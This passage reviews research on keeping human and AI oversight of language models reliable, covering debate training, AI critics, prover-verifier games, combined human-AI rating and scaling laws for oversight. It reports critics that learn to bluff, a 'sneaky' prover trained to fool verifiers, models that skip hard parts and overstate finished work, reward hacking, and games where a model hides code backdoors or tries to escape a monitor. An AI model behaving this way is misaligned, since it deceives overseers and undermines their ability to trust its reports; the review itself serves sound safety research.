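Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment earlier in 2026 but stressed a different result. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a smaller Llama model as one of the judges. Correctness rose during debate training. With the weaker judge, it ended up between the levels reached by training without a critic and training on the answer key. But the critics learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree with the solution, then attack it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

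Correctness can rise while a judge gets worse because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 82% of the time. If a harsh critic lowers those acceptance rates to 45% and 5%, its verdicts are right only 55% of the time, but a correct solution still earns 0.40 more than a wrong one on average, so the generator's incentive to be correct is unchanged. Training suffers when the critic's attacks succeed as often against correct solutions as against wrong ones, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

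Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, without needing such a limit. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so bluffing may be its best way to win. Critique length probably matters too, since Wells and colleagues' critics could write several times more than 150 words. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time. Wells and colleagues' main results also come from a single run of each version, so the ranking of the methods could partly reflect chance.

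### When a critic helps the judge

The critics in both experiments were trained as the experiments ran. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the simpler question of whether an untrained critic makes a judge's verdicts accurate enough to use as rewards. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, chose whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison condition, the first model argued for its own solution with no critic. The table gives the judges' mistakes as a percentage of all solutions.

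| Debaters and judge | Task | Wrong solutions accepted: no critic → critic | Correct solutions rejected: no critic → critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
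| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

The study tested each of the five pairings in four formats, with and without a critic and with and without further argument. In 14 of those 20 settings, at least 70% of the judge's errors were false positives, even though most solutions were correct and judges therefore had more chances to reject a correct solution than to accept a wrong one. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's solutions were wrong, so the 16.0% in the table means its judge accepted roughly 60% of the wrong ones. With a critic, it accepted about a third.

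False positives also do the most harm in training, since they reward the model for being wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses the same quantity, wrong answers accepted as a share of all answers, to rank training setups before training begins by how vulnerable they are to reward hacking.

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In those, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge did less checking with a critic present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of those made without a critic but only 31% of those made with one. On one problem, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the code handled zero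 as a special case and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no human checked the AI model's classifications of the judges' behaviour. The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with one as large as the debaters, the critic's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points on macro-F1, a score that weights correct and wrong solutions equally. The larger judge had become better at assessing solutions on its own, so the critic added less.

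Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening didn't measurably change the scores, but a rebuttal did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Differences between the critics may explain this. An untrained critic errs mostly by missing mistakes, which a rebuttal can't fix, while a critic trained to win learns to bluff, and the generator can answer the bluff in a rebuttal.

### Whether the critic needs training

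Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the value of having a critic from the value of training one. It drew 50 solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 50 critiques of each solution, and used best-of-N selection, which takes less compute, as a substitute for training. On programming problems without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered correctness. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference.

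In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, which led them to the opposite conclusion. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already gives, and it treats each problem separately. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to use one successful trick in almost every solution, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions and acknowledges that critic training might start to matter under heavier optimization.

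### What a test with human judges would have to add

Together these experiments are good evidence that a critic can make an AI judge's reward harder to exploit on problems with definite answers. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but its debaters argued for assigned answers about a text the judge couldn't see. The newer work lets the generator choose its own answer and shows that the answers themselves improve.

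The study doesn't show whether the generator becomes less misleading to people. The judge's steady accuracy in the debate runs depended on seeing the critique, but users would see only the solution. About a quarter of the trained generator's solutions were still wrong at the peak, and training had favoured solutions that survived a critique. The remaining errors, though fewer, could be harder for a person to spot than an untrained model's.

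Researchers could test this without having people supply the training rewards. They could train one generator with a critic and one without, then ask people to judge solutions from both generators and the starting model on problems that all three got wrong. About 400 verdicts per model would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in the false positive rate, if each verdict came from a different person. Showing the trained critic's objections to some judges would reveal whether its bluffs work on people, and whether people check the objections or defer to them. Including correct solutions would show how often the critic persuades judges to reject a correct solution they would otherwise have accepted.

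To test debate as a substitute for human approval, researchers would have to base the reward on people's verdicts, probably through an AI judge that they retrain on new human judgments as the debaters change tactics. They would also need tasks other than competition mathematics, because developers most want debate for work such as research planning, which has no answer key and where a critic can always find something to object to.

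## Changes to human feedback that make raters harder to mislead

Besides setting up debates, developers can show raters an AI's criticisms, train models to write answers that are easier to check, delay the rating until the consequences are clearer, or do without raters. Each remedy adds something that can fail, such as a critic, a simulator or a test suite, and training may teach the model to exploit those failures too.

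### Where human judgment still enters training

Developers now mix several training signals. One is the verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of correctness instead of a rater. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on such rewards an important part of producing models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's account of the 2025 GPT-4o update listed rewards for correctness and safety alongside users' ratings. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that developers use human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them. Constitutional AI still relies on people to write its principles.

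These accounts show where human approval influences AI models, but none gives proportions, so they don't establish how much of a current model's training depends on it. An AI rater that learned from people's labels can repeat their mistakes on answers that no person reads. A company can choose which version to release based on users' reactions, as happened with GPT-4o. And many tasks, such as giving advice, have no automatic check, so a person or a model trained on people's judgments has to choose the better answer.

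### Rewards that need no rater

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as sources of verifiable rewards. With these sources, sounding confident doesn't raise the reward for a wrong answer. Some developers also run the tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. A model can still raise its score from that judge by being persuasive.

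The model can also exploit whatever the check leaves out, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did when its reward was based on two tests. Longer test suites make this harder but not impossible. A proof checker examines every step, so it is much harder to get a faulty argument past it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model's work harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model couldn't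 reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions.

Verifiable rewards may therefore protect training from raters' mistakes but leave users more exposed to the model's mistakes. This problem may be avoidable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that a model's written reasoning may not lead an outside checker to the model's answer. In the same paper, rewarding better reasoning as well as correct answers improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

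### Training answers to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The researchers wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and to reject wrong ones even when the prover was trained to fool it.

The prover therefore had two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so. Each round began with a new verifier, trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, so a trick that worked in one round became a training example in the next. The prover then trained against this verifier with the reward

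$$R = \begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. The sign $s$ is 1 if the solution is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and −1 otherwise. In the helpful role, a solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is correct and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, these are reversed. A solution that scores no better than average gets −1 whether or not it is correct, so both roles have to be convincing.

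Seventy-five contractors then judged the solutions, again with 45 seconds for each and a balance of correct and incorrect ones. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as the starting model's, even though it solved substantially more problems. This is direct evidence that training against a small AI verifier can help people judge solutions. But average accuracy combines two kinds of error, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

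Some of the tricks that fooled the verifier may also work on people. In a pilot study, ten contractors who had one minute per solution became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say the study may be flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, which could have led to learning or fatigue. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the decline, since learning would have made the contractors more accurate.

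The verifier's size also matters. A verifier pretrained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers also trained separate provers to attack verifiers of different sizes. After the first round, none of these provers learned to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth and last round.

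OpenAI reports that the game also improved accuracy only half as much as training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check but has the same answer. In their experiments with smaller models, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original game. They acknowledge that the original game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

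Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator has to present those too. Kim and Lee's reward penalizes convincing translations of wrong answers, but calculating that penalty requires an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues, whose game also needs an answer key, hope that clear writing learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one set of problems.

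Later work on legibility doesn't settle this. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility differently, and that reasoning can look coherent at each point while skipping a step that only a stronger model could fill in. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory behind these games assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which a hurried rater may not do.

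### AI critics

Critics can also advise human raters directly, without a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Labelers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. When people had written the summaries to mislead, assisted labelers found the planted flaws 50% more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but they were also better at criticizing them. However, the models could sometimes recognize a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close that gap.

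In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then ranked critiques of that code. Because they knew of at least one bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT but more than the unassisted contractors. CriticGPT can be set to flag more passages, which finds more bugs but also produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues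 did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's value, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted objections that merely sounded right.

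Training can give a critic the same faults as the model it reviews. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings, which could reward persuasive but false objections as well as true ones. The planted bugs reduce this risk, but contractors still had to judge the critic's other claims for themselves. CriticGPT and ChatGPT also began from the same checkpoint, so they may miss some of the same errors. McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to train another model on the assisted ratings, so they don't know whether that model would have written better code. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

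### Combining human and AI ratings

Developers can have people check only the cases where an AI rater is unsure. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

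Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in the earlier rounds. In a later experiment, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

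Two later studies found less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined people's ratings with GPT-5-mini's on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement from merging human and AI answers. Across 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe actions by AI agents, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, raters and confidence measures. Even with the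 best merging rule for each combination, the merged verdicts averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources.

All three studies also measured how AI help changed people's accuracy on questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

| Help shown to raters | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
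| Two possible answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Three possible answers with explanations (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| The task split into parts, mostly already answered (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The last column matters most for training because it covers the errors that only people could have corrected. In Shi and colleagues' study, people without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people given three possible answers to choose from. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Jain and Xu and their colleagues also tested help only where the AI was unsure, which may explain some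 of the difference.

Google DeepMind anticipated this problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Giving raters evidence without a verdict seems safer, but an AI still chooses the evidence and could mislead them by leaving something out. If people see only the cases where the AI rater is uncertain, the model being trained could find wrong answers that the AI rater confidently accepts, and no person would see them. None of the three studies trained a model against the combined ratings, so they don't show how quickly that would happen.

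### Ratings given after the outcome

Instead of leaving raters to guess how advice will turn out, *RLHS* shows them a simulated outcome first. Immediate and hindsight ratings correspond to different averages of the user's eventual benefit, $U$:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\,[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\,[U]$$

Here $w$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The first formula draws $w$ from $b$, the rater's beliefs after reading the advice, and the second draws it from $P$, a simulator's prediction made without access to the advice.

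In the paper's shopping task, buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it. If the assistant claims that one does, the customer buys it expecting a benefit of 1 and gives a high rating. The simulated outcome shows that the feature is missing and the benefit is actually −1. An honest assistant would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a benefit of 0, so it gets the higher rating when the customer rates after seeing the outcome.

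When people tried the assistants, their average benefit was 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight and −0.16 with the one trained on immediate ratings. Hindsight training also seems to have helped on other tasks. It raised the model's average score on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly, to 0.43.

*RLHS* argues that a model has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, because the simulator does not receive the model's advice. But the advice still affects what the customer does. A model could learn to steer people towards products whose faults the simulator misses. It could also talk them out of good purchases, since customers who bought nothing in the tests with people received no further information. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly learned to discourage users from travelling. The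 simulator's task was also easy, because each product had only a price and eight listed features. Predicting the results of medical or career advice would be much harder.

### Experts, time and pay

Better raters would help only if they caught errors that others miss. McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still found fewer planted bugs than the models did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. Specialists could fill some of those gaps, but training a model on their verdicts would still reward it for any error they missed.

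Giving raters more time may not help much by itself. Shi and colleagues found that people's accuracy did not consistently improve even when they spent substantially longer on a task. Practice looks more promising. In Jain and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of individual raters without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in the last, although weaker raters may have dropped out in between. Taking the majority verdict also improved accuracy, but it required an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

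There is less evidence on pay. Recchia and colleagues' bonuses had no clear effect, and Kirchner and colleagues paid contractors for completing tasks, without telling them which of their verdicts were right. Developers could mix planted errors into ordinary work, pay raters for finding them and show them the ones they missed. This would also measure the raters' false positive rate. But McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the ones people had already caught in ChatGPT's code, so skill at finding planted errors may not fully carry over to finding errors a model makes itself. Developers would also need to update the planted errors regularly, because the model's mistakes change as it trains.

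## Whether human approval fails at some level of capability

Planted errors, practised raters and AI critics are meant to help people keep judging a model's work accurately as the model improves. Researchers disagree about how long these methods can work. Some expect human approval to stop being a reliable sign of correctness once models do work that people can't check. Others expect it to become less reliable gradually, and sooner on some tasks than on others. A more optimistic group thinks approval can stay reliable because checking work is easier than producing it, better models make fewer mistakes, and AI can help with the checking.

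### Work that people cannot follow

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explains why human approval might fail. As long as people can read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, developers can find a problem and fix it. A system smarter than its overseers might do things too complex for them to follow, with flaws too subtle to catch. Hubinger did not think this had happened by late 2025. Models sometimes did more work than a person could quickly read, but none of it was fundamentally beyond human understanding.

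Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, is more optimistic overall but expects the same difficulty. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that once people can't understand a model's actions, developers would be trying to raise its score on a test they couldn't inspect or entirely rely on. He hopes people will only need to check an automated researcher about as capable as themselves, which could then work out how to supervise stronger systems. But Anthropic's oversight research focused on hard, loosely defined tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress on them.

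Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define such tasks more precisely in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and it is hard to supervise if human judgment of it is systematically flawed. One example is deciding from a body of experiments whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Automated researchers built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so ten papers resting on one false assumption could look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

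These tasks are by definition ones where human judgment is flawed, so it isn't surprising that approval is unreliable on them. It is harder to say how many important tasks are like this, and how flawed human judgment is on them. Raters can have a consistent bias and still approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### Limits set by the cost of checking

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that a shortage of review time will usually become a problem before a lack of understanding does. People could understand most actions of a slightly superhuman system if they spent long enough on each, but there would be too many to review that carefully. If AI agents submit 1,000 code changes a day to ten reviewers who each work eight hours, each change gets under five minutes.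 Doubling the agents' output halves that time, even if no single change becomes harder to understand.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), his colleague Ryan Greenblatt describes an uneven decline, based on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the apparent quality of AI outputs was improving faster than their actual quality, especially where checking was difficult. On large tasks, the models often skipped the tricky parts and reported that they had finished. Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but runs in which the model cheated and overstated its results could look better to the reviewer while accomplishing less.

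In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like those he gave the models. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and automatic checks don't help. This is one researcher's experience with two models that have since been replaced, and he acknowledges that he gives models unusually difficult work.

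Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others, and that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. This is a reason to expect human approval to fail unevenly across skills. He also says that when developers train models to follow written principles, an AI usually does the grading. People may therefore hand over most of the grading before they become unable to judge the work, and the AI graders could have limits too.

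### Why approval might keep working

Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than producing it. A football fan can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a buyer can compare phones without being able to build one. Research is harder to judge, but he argued that the principle still holds. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

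However, agreement doesn't show that the reviewers were right. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and reviewers with the same blind spot would make the same mistakes. Leike also gives a counterexample from consumer products. Buyers can't easily test nutritional supplements, and sellers flood the market with ones that don't work or don't contain what the label claims.

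Leike warned that answers built to deceive may be much harder to check than ordinary ones, and that models would at some point learn to fool human evaluators. A reader commenting on his earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. If so, the ease of checking ordinary work is weak evidence that people can check work that a model has learned to make convincing.

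Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, relies more on evidence from existing models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he observes that more reinforcement learning has produced models that follow developers' intentions better, and that each release seems to reduce reward hacking. He expects that a well-behaved model can help supervise a slightly stronger successor, which could then help supervise the next. Leike reports that automated audits of Claude models showed similar progress during 2025. In these audits, one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result, so they would miss any bad behaviour that the judge failed to recognise.

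Some organizations already use AI routinely to help check work. By late 2025, an AI reviewer was examining every code change at OpenAI, according to Maja Trębacz of OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. About 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, but that figure measures human approval rather than correctness. Trębacz recalls dismissing some comments on her own code and learning only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. She also warns that developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe, and that the same model both wrote and reviewed code.

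Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the research group Transluce, argues in *Oversight Assistants* that developers can train specialised AI helpers without waiting for better general models. Finding a prompt that makes a chatbot give harmful advice may take a huge search, but a person can easily confirm that the advice is harmful. Transluce used a similar approach to train a small model that explained the activity inside neural networks better than GPT-4 did. The approach is strongest when there is a flaw to find, because a failed search doesn't prove that an answer is correct. A rater could still approve an error the helper missed.

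### A simple threshold

A small calculation shows how optimists and pessimists can both be partly right. Suppose the reward for an answer is the chance that a rater approves it. A correct answer then earns the true positive rate (TPR) on average, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate (FPR). The average advantage of being right is

$$\text{advantage} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Raters give correct answers more approval than wrong ones, on average, only when this number is above zero. At zero, they give both the same approval, and below zero, they give wrong answers more. The table compares two invented models.

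| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 90% |
| Correct answers approved (TPR) | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved (FPR) | 30% | 70% |
| All answers approved | 60% | 79% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 20% | about 9% |
| Reward advantage of being right | 50 points | 10 points |

Someone who uses only approved answers is better off with the stronger model, because 9% of its approved answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the weaker model's. This advantage comes mainly from the stronger model's higher accuracy before rating. Keeping only approved answers raises accuracy from 60% to 80% for the weaker model, but only from 90% to 91% for the stronger one.

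Light training on approval would also improve the stronger model's accuracy only about one-thirteenth as much as the weaker model's. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the gain in correctness under light optimization pressure is proportional to $c(1-c)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$, where $c$ is the share of answers that are correct. This product is 0.12 for the weaker model and 0.009 for the stronger one.

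A stronger model can do more harm than a weaker one even if raters approve fewer of its errors. Suppose raters approve 12 wrong answers out of every 100 from the weaker model and 7 from the stronger. If people give the stronger model more important work, and each approved error does twice as much harm, the total harm is higher.

The average approval rate can also hide a problem that has already begun. Suppose raters approve half of the stronger model's wrong answers 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but raters approve the more convincing half more often than they approve correct answers. With enough optimization for approval, these convincing wrong answers would displace correct ones.

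Nobody has shown that real models follow the path in the table. The false positive rate can rise just because a model's obvious mistakes disappear. People already overlook many errors on difficult questions, and some newer models are more persuasive. But sycophancy has not risen consistently with model size, and better tools for raters could lower the false positive rate while models improve.

### How the gap in skill affects oversight

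Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as models improve. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to thwart an opponent. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, players try to identify a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

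Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer ($E_G$) and one as opponent ($E_H$). The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena score, to see which role improved more as general ability increased.

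They also modelled oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. This is the process Garriga-Alonso hopes for. The table shows the estimated chance that every stage succeeds, with the best number of stages, when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
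|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge; debaters gain almost nothing | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Players looking for the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The model hiding the backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor; the escaping AI gains almost nothing | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who guessed would win a single debate 50% of the time. The results on questions from TruthfulQA are more encouraging. More capable models were better judges but won no more often as debaters, so the result depended more on the judge's ability than on how far ahead the debaters were. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth, more capable models did little better in either role.

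Adding stages helps only if the overseer has an advantage from checking. Suppose overseer and opponent are equally matched when their general abilities are equal, and both ratings rise point for point with general ability. One stage across a 400-point gap in ability succeeds 9% of the time, but two stages of 200 points succeed only 6% of the time, because both have to work. If checking is easy enough to give the overseer a 400-point advantage, one stage across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time and two succeed 58%. The optimists' plan to have each model supervise the next therefore depends on their claim that checking work is easier than producing it.

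These games are a weak basis for predicting how approval training will go. The models were told to deceive but were not trained against the overseer, which is how Kenton and colleagues' generator learned its most effective tricks. None of the overseers were human. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models wrote more working backdoors but were no better at getting a working one past the inspector. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

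Chatbot Arena scores are also an imperfect measure of general ability, since they partly reflect voters' tastes. The estimates in the table assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the tested models and that failure at one stage doesn't affect the next. The results are more useful for comparing games than for estimating the chance that people will lose control of a real system.

### Signs that a threshold is near

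Developers could watch for the threshold by measuring TPR − FPR for each new model on tasks with known answers. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a similar measure, the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after an AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an AI argues for the wrong answer. If these probabilities equaled the approval rates in the invented example, the measure would fall from 0.98 to 0.13 between the two models.

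In a small test on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, correct answers had the largest advantage under debate, and that advantage grew as the AI systems became better at persuading the judge. The advantage also tended to grow when the judge heard only one argument, a setup meant to resemble RLHF. However, the researchers told the models when to argue for a wrong answer, and the only judge was a small AI model, so the trend may not hold for stronger models or human raters.

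The measurement requires more questions as models become more accurate. With the stronger model's rates, developers would need about 140 correct and 140 wrong answers to distinguish a 10-point advantage from none at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer about 1,400 questions to produce 140 wrong answers, and one that is right 99% of the time would have to answer about 14,000.

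Shlegeris suggests studying how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it. If raters needed twice as long with each new model to keep the false positive rate at 30%, a fixed budget would soon be too small. Developers could also count errors that emerge after approval. Trębacz's team tracks how many problems get past its code reviewer, although it can only count those that someone eventually discovers.

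Different tasks would reach the threshold at different times because errors come to light in different ways. A proof checker can reject a faulty formal proof however persuasive it is, and a crash shows that a program is faulty. But a subtle security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and bad career advice may never be traceable to the chatbot that gave it. The threshold also depends on raters' skill and time, so the same model could be past it for a hurried novice and well short of it for an expert with plenty of time.

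Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for tasks with no known answers. Researchers could take work that experts can judge but novices can't, and test how well novices judge it with AI help. They could also use research problems solved after the model's training data ends, so the answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. Both depend on people having already found the right answer, so neither can directly test judgments on problems that no one has solved.
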